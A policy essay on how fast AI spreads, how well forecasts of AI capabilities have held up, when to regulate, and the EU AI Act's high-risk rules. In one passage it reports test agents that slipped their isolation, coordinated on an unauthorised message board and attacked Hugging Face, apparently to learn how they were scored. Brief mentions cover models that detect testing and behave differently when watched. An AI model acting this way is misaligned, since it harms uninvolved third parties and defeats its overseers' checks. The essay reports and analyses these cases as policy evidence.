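Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that time to be long. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, innovation (turning those methods into products), and people's decisions to adopt the products. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, adds diffusion as a final step, in which organisations, laws and norms change to support what people have adopted. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, building the next large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool in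 large numbers is diffusion.

Different things limit the speed of each step. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says that developers of a self-driving car or an agent that books travel have to let it fail under real conditions before it can learn from the failures, and that people may not want to be the guinea pigs. Diffusion takes even longer because people have to reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades, however fast the models improve.

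*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that governments and others have many chances to shape AI's benefits and risks, because these arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed. On this view, they needn't worry so much about how quickly capabilities improve. The paper also argues that the limits on AI's power are largely external to it, so an AI that redesigned itself would not escape them. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay in modernising it.

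As evidence, they note that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on a given day. In one survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year.

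These figures cover 2024 and 2025. The share of American adults who use AI nearly every day has since grown quickly, more than doubling between March and August 2026, but we can't infer from this that hospitals and law firms are reorganising nearly as fast.

Lazar objects that AI can reach the public much faster than earlier technologies could. Companies that build or finance the most advanced models also control the software that most of society depends on, so they can deliver a new model through an ordinary update. Larry Page and Sergey Brin's research on ranking web pages took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, research on predicting clicks could go from an academic conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. Start-ups have even built products around abilities they expect future models to have.

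Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". They care about how many people use a capability, for how long and for what purpose. They accept that AI's instant availability makes its spread feel overwhelming, because people constantly have to decide whether to use it, but they think this availability has sped up diffusion only slightly.

The two sides are partly talking about different harms. AI can't replace most of a country's clerks until employers have reorganised their offices, so Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on working hours are relevant to harms like that. But a distressed person can have a damaging conversation with a chatbot on the day it is released, and a criminal can use AI to break into computers even if no one else has adopted it. Average use is the wrong measure for these harms, and an update to a system may be enough to cause them.

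A longer critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that institutions are slow to adopt AI but argues that this is evidence about the institutions rather than about AI. A change can arrive gradually and still be unlike any earlier one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took a long time to reshape economies, but electricity gave people's minds better tools to work with, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself. If the comparison is wrong, the speed at which electricity spread is a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

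The critique's author also expects Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them to prove wrong, as similar claims about chess did. In 1996 the chess master David Levy said he would stake his life on Garry Kasparov beating IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won by four to two, and lost the rematch the following year. Kasparov then argued for years that a person working with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer improved the computer's play.

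This is persuasive as a warning about capabilities but less so against the diffusion argument, since a computer can become unbeatable at chess without changing much else. The author also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. That is a large concession for anyone deciding how much time governments have, though its importance depends on which harms governments are preparing for.

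Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then do the same, is the development that would count most heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. In 2025 they acknowledged that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it, but they thought researchers were nowhere near doing so. By November 2026 they were setting up an organisation to gather evidence on the prospects for such self-improvement, among other things. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

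### Forecasts of what AI can do

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic, but anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

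Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, included his own forecasts, which were higher than most. The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, devised the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

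| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
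| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd also reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd had given such progress a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

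Todd gives two explanations for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he hedged between the faster trend and the slower one before it. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. On the curve he has in mind, going from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay very low for a long time and then become high within a year or so. A legislator therefore can't infer from a model's 4% score on a dangerous task that the danger is far away.

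Forecasts have sometimes been close, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's review also covers a period of unusually fast progress, and the same people might have been too optimistic in a slower one.

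Bold public predictions have fared worse. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled only five well-known claims by August. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true, but the prediction that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 did not. These hit rates are hard to interpret because they depend on how bold the predictions were and who chose them.

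### When will AI do AI research?

The forecast with the most serious implications concerns AI that does AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has changed its dates several times within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, later revised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for when AI would replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to around the middle of 2028. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the dates had hardly moved and the group felt somewhat more confident in them.

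Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised the forecast. They wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

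Their main reason was a report by METR on Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the overall test score of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, by about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model.

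The 1.7 estimate is quite uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% is explicitly a guess. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, unlike much research. METR also removed from the public version the evidence for its view that growth in computing power can't explain the change. Lifland and colleagues couldn't work out why their model had been so wrong, and different ways of reworking the forecast gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

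The forecast may well be wrong by a year or more in either direction, but dismissing it would be a mistake, because Todd considers these forecasters among the most accurate so far. Their latest error is also worrying, because they were already known for expecting rapid progress and actual progress seems to have been even faster.

### Forecasts of what people will do with it

Nobody has scored forecasts of AI's social effects as systematically, but several prominent warnings have proved too strong. In the 2000s and early 2010s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the activist Eli Pariser warned that the internet would trap people among opinions like their own, in what Pariser called filter bubbles. Lazar thinks they moved too quickly from what the technology could do to what it would do, and that the reality has turned out to be much more complicated. The experiments on feeds similarly found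 real but small effects. Lazar also doubts that targeted advertising turns people into puppets, since research shows that its effects are modest at best.

Once language models could write fluently, some people expected synthetic content to destroy democratic institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI manipulation of elections among the risks that many people thought imminent but that did not materialise. "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery seems to feed a user's delusions, surprised most observers. Writers on technology had long discussed chatbots and mental health, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is much easier to expect some effect on mental health than to predict which one.

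In 2021 Kokotajlo published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which he has since evaluated in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he conceded in a discussion with one of them that his predictions about society were mostly not even in the right direction.

Forecasters have done better when they predicted that little would change. Todd finds that he and most others were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This fits the diffusion argument, though a two-year delay is too short to show whether the change will take one decade or four.

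Social effects are harder to predict partly because people respond to the predictions. If platforms and election officials prepared for deepfakes because of the warnings, the warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted. Lazar makes the same claim about bias, and this one needs the same kind of evidence, because without it any failed prediction could be counted as a successful warning. Social effects are also harder to measure than capabilities, since researchers can give every new model the same test but have no agreed test for the health of a democracy.

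AI may eventually improve the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems in a summer 2026 tournament, but by so little that chance could easily explain the difference. A year earlier the professionals had won clearly. The prediction has held so far, but AI reached a near tie so quickly that it is hard to be very confident the prediction will keep holding.

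### Two capabilities that arrived in 2026

Hacking is one capability that people foresaw in outline. In April 2025 Lazar wrote that even fairly ordinary AI could decisively shift the balance between cyberattack and defence. He could foresee this because language models could already write code and most software was known to have flaws. The forecasters who underestimated progress on Cybench also expected improvement, but less than occurred.

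In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

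On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A capability that was still in the future in early spring was in a commercial product by the summer. The organisations with early access had about two months before the public got a restricted version. They could use that time well only if they already had people who could repair software quickly. A government can encourage organisations to have such people without knowing when the next jump in capabilities will come.

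The break-in at Hugging Face in July was harder to foresee. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

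A forecaster could have extrapolated the skill from earlier models. It would have been much harder to predict that the agents would work together to use it against a company that had nothing to do with OpenAI's test, in order to better understand their marks. Benchmarks measure what a model can do when asked, but they are a poor guide to what many copies of it will do unprompted. That behavior depends on details of training and supervision that outsiders rarely see.

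The incident also challenges the claim that risks arise at deployment and not during development. Another company was harmed although no customer was using these agents, and the harm did not require a product to spread or an institution to reorganise itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting agents to the internet for a test is already a form of deployment, and that better isolation would have been an ordinary external limit on them. That reply seems reasonable, but it means someone has to be ready by the time of a test inside the laboratory, which may happen months before the product's release and without the public knowing.

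## Is it better to make rules early or late?

Disputes about when to make AI rules are largely about whether it is worse to regulate the wrong thing or to act too late, and about how soon the chance to act will end.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the dilemma now named after him in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early in a technology's life, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

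History is more encouraging than this suggests, because societies have sometimes controlled a technology in time. Collingridge relied mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s with nuclear power and pollution, and on the history of the car, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Since then, industrial democracies have brought many such risks under control. They have done best where a new technology causes a familiar kind of damage. For example, chemists already understand what comes out of a new engine's exhaust.

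The risks of nuclear power and aviation are harder to understand in advance, because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes. Both have still become very safe. A limited number of competent organisations run the reactors and aircraft, so regulators know whom to monitor, and engineers add several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't become a disaster.

Frontier models share one of these advantages, since only a few companies can train them. Embedded AI systems mostly don't, because thousands of employers, schools and hospitals use them in different ways. AI also poses two kinds of risk that the UCLA article counts among the hardest to manage: those that depend on how people respond to a technology, and those that come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

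Social media feeds are at the late stage of the dilemma. Politicians, advertisers and small businesses have already built their routines around them, but researchers have measured only some of their effects, and even that took time. In 2021, Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* described regulators as "operating in the dark" because they couldn't see how platforms' algorithms promoted content. Nobody yet knows how much feeds have changed society as a whole, because shared effects are so hard to test. Collingridge may therefore have been too optimistic about half of his dilemma, since a technology can become entrenched without its consequences ever becoming clear.

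How quickly a system can be changed also depends on who wants the change. A platform can alter its ranking in an afternoon, as Facebook did after the 2020 election, but a regulator who wants the same change needs legal authority, evidence and probably several years in court.

AI agents seem to be at an earlier stage. The break-in at Hugging Face showed how little even a leading developer knew about what large groups of its agents would do. But most organisations haven't yet reorganised their work around agents, and designers can still decide what an agent may access, what it records and when it has to ask a person. This is an inference from how new agents are, and it may not stay true for long because regular use of AI is growing fast.

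### How lock-in happens

Lock-in occurs when investment, habit and dependence make an arrangement hard to reverse, which can happen even if none of the people involved would choose it again.

Once investors have paid for a data centre, they need customers for it, so they have a reason to oppose rules that would reduce demand. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The people a rule would protect are often harder to organise than investors. As the UCLA article points out, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone.

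The effect of habit is harder to see. Staff learn one way of doing a job and stop practising the old one. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI may have lost some of their skill. If so, a regulator who withdrew the software would leave patients worse off than before it was introduced, at least for a while.

Data can also tie people to a system. A company can improve its product using records of customer behavior that a newcomer doesn't have. An employer with ten years of job applications stored in one vendor's format may not want to move them. Similarly, X users kept following the accounts that the algorithm had apparently led them to follow.

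The most serious form is dependence. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, counts a system as infrastructure partly because replacing it would cause serious disruption. Herrera doesn't test this framework on data, but a recent case fits it. Fortune (2026) reported that when US export controls blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models, a British lawmaker said hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it a lesson in relying too heavily on a few providers. If a safety regulator found a dangerous fault in such a model, withdrawing it could also hurt the people who depend on it.

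An early rule can prevent one kind of lock-in but create another, because rules can become locked in too. Companies hire compliance staff and design products to fit the law, and a firm that has already paid to meet a requirement may be glad that its newer rivals also have to pay. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are much harder to change than people expect.

### A worked example

A small model helps to show when each danger is worse. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented.

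Suppose a government can make a rule now or wait until it knows whether a harm is real. The early rule costs *c*, including paperwork, enforcement and any benefits people lose because of it. The harm is real with probability *p* and would do damage *H* if nobody acted. An early rule would prevent a share *a* of that damage, and a late rule would prevent a share *e*. The late rule costs *k* times as much, but the government makes it only if the harm turns out to be real.

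The expected cost of acting early is the cost of the rule plus the damage it is likely to miss:

c + p(1 − a)H

Waiting costs nothing if the harm isn't real. If it is real, there is a late rule to pay for and some damage that comes too soon for the rule to prevent, or that it fails to stop. The expected cost of waiting is:

p[kc + (1 − e)H]

Acting early is better if it has the lower expected cost. Subtracting p(1 − a)H from both sides of the comparison leaves a simple condition:

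c < p[kc + (a − e)H]

The right-hand side is the expected saving from acting early, which is the cost of the late rule plus the extra damage that the early rule prevents. The table shows four cases in which the early rule costs 10 and the late one costs twice as much (c = 10 and k = 2).

| Case | p | H | a | e | Expected saving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible future harm | 0.05 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Wait |
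| Irreversible future harm | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 | Act early |
| Same irreversible harm, badly fitting early rule | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 | Wait |
| Known present harm that is hardening | 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50 | Act early |

For the irreversible harm, the saving is 0.05 × [20 + (0.8 − 0.1) × 1,000] = 36, well above the rule's cost of 10.

Whether a rule should come early or late depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If an AI tutor turns out to teach fractions badly, schools could replace it, and a late rule would work slightly better than an early one because lawmakers would know what had gone wrong. But if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, a late rule could do very little, so early action is worth it even though this harm will probably never happen.

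That conclusion depends on the early rule working reasonably well. With these numbers, the rule has to prevent more than 28% of the damage to be worth making early. If it prevents only 20%, waiting is slightly better, even though the possible harm is just as large. Someone can therefore take catastrophic risk very seriously and still oppose a particular law meant to reduce it.

The present harm might be discrimination by hiring software, which more employers are building their recruitment around every year. The harm is certain and a late rule would cost more and achieve less, so the case for acting now is strong. But a present harm doesn't always call for an immediate rule. If nobody yet knows how to test the software properly, an early rule might prevent only half of the damage and a later one 80%. The expected saving would then fall to −10, and the government should wait.

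The late rule does worse in the model partly because of lock-in, but haste matters too. Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026) predicts that a US government that feels it has no control over AI "will lunge and take over the whole thing". The improvised controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may be a milder example. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules" in an interview reported by Nusca (2026). Without an early law, these companies were still regulated, but the rules were harder for them to predict.

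Two of the model's simplifications make waiting look better than it often is. The model assumes that a government that waits will learn the truth and then act on it, but the evidence may stay unclear or lobbyists may block the law. It also treats the early rule as a single, permanent choice, but a legislature might revise the rule or learn from it.

The model also adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. A rule that costs a software company 50 and saves job applicants 10 therefore counts as a net loss, whether or not the company is entitled to harm the applicants. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 50, although many people would pay extra to avoid the catastrophe. The model can also favour early action on both hiring software and dangerous viruses without showing which should take priority when the regulator has only one engineer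 available.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

Bengio and colleagues call the problem of timing AI policy the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report was written to inform governments and contains no policy recommendations, so they don't favor either option.

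Waiting may not produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards, without waiting for proof of danger, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Many people would ask for more evidence before passing a law. Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and 15 others argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that there should be strong evidence of the risks behind any "highly committal" policy. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to first understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Such demands can delay rules on present harms as well as future ones. Jacob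 Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, said there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination".

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies decide what to publish about their own products. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers couldn't learn from the failure.

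Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults a demographic group, but subtler biases often survive the training that removes the insults. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. If lawmakers act only on existing evidence, they will tend to neglect harms that are difficult to study or haven't happened yet.

Casper and colleagues also compare demands for more AI evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. They point out that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison fits present harms better than future capabilities, because by the 1960s doctors had studied large numbers of people who already smoked. Damage to the ozone layer, which Casper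 and colleagues also mention, is a better precedent for future harms. Scientists predicted it before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce information.

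They propose 15 such measures, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared governments in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. In the worked example, a process rule would have a low c. It could also make a later substantive rule fit better, a benefit not included in the model.

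Critics might object that these measures would burden developers or lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this, and that if the information persuades a legislature to go further, evidence-based policy has worked as intended. That seems right, though they may be too confident that process rules have almost no downside. The UCLA article notes that environmental impact assessments, which governments hoped would guide decisions in advance, have often become largely procedural, and the same could happen to AI risk assessments.

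Casper and colleagues see part of this danger. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the faults they find, since the documents could be used in court. Casper and colleagues would therefore make documentation compulsory, open it to outside scrutiny and let courts compare one developer's records with another's. Even then, a regulator would need enough skilled staff to notice when a long report had left out the important part.

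The two sides agree more than their argument about evidence suggests. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, opposed a rush to regulate, arguing that nobody will truly understand advanced AI's effects until someone has built it, but it also called disclosure requirements useful. Bommasani and his co-authors likewise supported incident reporting and a registry, although Casper and colleagues criticize them for giving regulators no particular role in either.

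The remaining disagreement is about substantive rules, and Casper and colleagues don't say how much evidence would justify one. The worked example suggests that the standard should vary by case. In the example, an early rule is justified if the probability of harm is above about 1.4% for the irreversible harm, 8.3% for the badly fitting rule, and 20% for the hardening present harm. The reversible harm doesn't justify an early rule at any probability. A legislature that demanded the same proof in all four cases would act too late on some and too early on others.

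### Will there be later chances to act?

One argument for waiting is that developers would have to build a dangerous AI system, test it, release it and connect it to other things before it could cause a catastrophe, and people could step in at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues discuss this as the argument from "checkpoints for intervention". Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks mostly arise at deployment supports it.

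In the worked example, this is the claim that e is high. For the irreversible harm, waiting is better if late action can prevent more than 62% of the damage. Suppose there are three checkpoints, each with a 50% chance of stopping the harm. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%, so waiting is better. But if all three fail for the same reason, such as a lack of inspectors who understand the technology, they are no better than one checkpoint, so the chance falls to 50% and early action is better.

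Checkpoints probably don't fail independently. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass both the developer's evaluation and an outside one. Companies under commercial pressure may neglect several precautions at once. At Hugging Face, the harm occurred during testing, which many people would have considered a checkpoint.

Winter and Bullock partly accept the case for waiting. They oppose strict rules now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. But they also think governments need years to prepare to act. If governments start preparing only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

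They would therefore spend almost unlimited public money on preparation, reasoning that if AI transforms society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over. This argument is persuasive for money but less so for skilled staff, who are scarcer. Governments could still do far more. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, although Britain has a much smaller economy.

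### Can an early rule lock in the wrong remedy?

On 29 September 2026, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky warned against government control of AI in *Hardcore Software*, pointing to what happened with encryption. He had already argued in a July conversation with Jaffee and Puccini (2026), on Andreessen Horowitz's website, that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they understood it. Neely (2026), in *AI regulation*, draws the more general lesson from the September post that if lawmakers write rules before anyone agrees on how a technology fails, the rules "tend to lock the wrong fix in place" and are very hard to remove.

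The encryption rules did last too long. Until 1996 the US government classified encryption tools as munitions and strictly limited the strength of exported tools, according to New America, a US think tank. Many companies sold weaker versions of their products abroad, and others couldn't enter foreign markets at all. By the mid-1990s experts projected billions of dollars in losses. The Clinton administration had relaxed the export controls by about 2000, after decades of disputes described in *Regulating Contested Reality*, published by Technology's Stories.

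But these rules mostly responded to conditions at the time. They made some sense when hardly anyone except armies and spies used encryption, and they stayed in force after ordinary businesses needed it. The history is good evidence that rules are hard to remove, but weaker evidence that lawmakers who try to look ahead will guess wrong.

Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They contrast this with the government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think has held up better. But in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (2025), the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern cites the big technology platforms, which grew out of that approach, as a case of regulators waiting until a technology was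 very difficult to control. Both views can be right, since waiting helped the internet grow rapidly but also let the platforms become powerful.

A bad rule can also do harm that nobody notices. Winter and Bullock suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear energy has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. According to the UCLA article, pollution from US coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone, while the projected toll of the Chernobyl disaster is about 4,000. The same article credits precautions built into nuclear plants with much of their safety record, so we can't conclude that the rules simply failed. But anyone proposing a strict AI rule should count the useful systems it would stop companies from building.

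Neely proposes enforcing existing law against present harms and having each organisation write down who is responsible for what its AI agents do. This avoids the danger of new rules that fit badly, and is sensible advice for the next year. It helps much less with irreversible harms, because lawsuits usually come too late to prevent them.

A legislature can also make an early rule easier to undo by giving it an expiry date or trying it on a small scale first. Collingridge gave similar advice about technology, recommending that several options be kept open so that society doesn't come to rely on any one of them. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often overlook this advice. Ahern favours pilot regulations and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. These give quick feedback and limit the harm if either the rule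 or the product fails. They suit hiring software and AI tutors better than catastrophic risks, where even one failure could be unacceptable.

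## How does the law treat AI systems already in use?

The main European law on AI systems already in use is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It sorts systems by risk, according to a European Commission overview. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems only if they meet a long list of requirements. Providers of chatbots and image generators must make clear that people are dealing with a machine or looking at its output. The Act has no rules for systems below that level of risk, such as spam filters. The Commission places the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU in this group. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

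### The high-risk list

*Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists eight areas of high-risk use, which cover many of the decisions that worry critics of embedded AI systems. The employment entry covers software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, monitors workers or assigns them tasks based on their behaviour. Another entry covers credit scoring and the systems public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The Dutch tax authority's risk model would probably count as high-risk if an authority introduced it now.

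The list classifies systems by their purpose, so it reflects the consequences for people more closely than the technology. It includes credit scoring, which fails Lazar's strict test for an algorithmic intermediary, but not spam filters, which pass it. One gap is that the credit scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not cover a fraud detector that led a bank to freeze someone's account.

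Workday's defence in the Mobley case, that it made none of the decisions, would probably not remove its software from the European list of high-risk systems. The entry on hiring covers tools for filtering and evaluating candidates, whoever makes the final choice. But a provider may conclude that its product isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Authorities can overrule that conclusion, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system recommends which jobseekers to refer to employers. Its provider can't use the exception, because the recommendations directly affect who gets considered.

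Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess and reduce risks, use data good enough to limit discriminatory results, keep logs, write detailed documentation and allow for human oversight. Before selling a system, they must complete a "conformity assessment", a check that it meets the requirements. For hiring software, the provider carries out this check itself.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

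The official reason is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, but they missed their August 2025 deadline. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but without them they can't easily tell what counts as good enough data or adequate oversight. The Commission first proposed starting the duties once the standards were available. The European Parliament, in the press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued for fixed dates so that companies would know when the duties would start, and the final law includes them.

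Legislators knew what hiring software was and what could go wrong with it, but officials still hadn't settled how to check it two years after the Act entered into force. This delay is evidence against the argument, sometimes made by people who want to start with existing systems, that doing so is easier because the harms are already known.

### Systems sold before the rules apply

Many systems will escape the requirements even after December 2027. *Article 111*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains the rules for AI that is already on the market. For hiring software, one can work through the current text as follows:

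1. Does the system do something the Act bans? If so, the ban applies however old the system is.
2. If it is a permitted high-risk system, did it reach the EU market before 2 December 2027? If not, all the requirements apply.
3. If it did, has its design changed significantly since that date? If so, the requirements apply in full. If not, the vendor and the employers who use the system are exempt.
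4. Is it intended for public authorities? If so, it has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed it.

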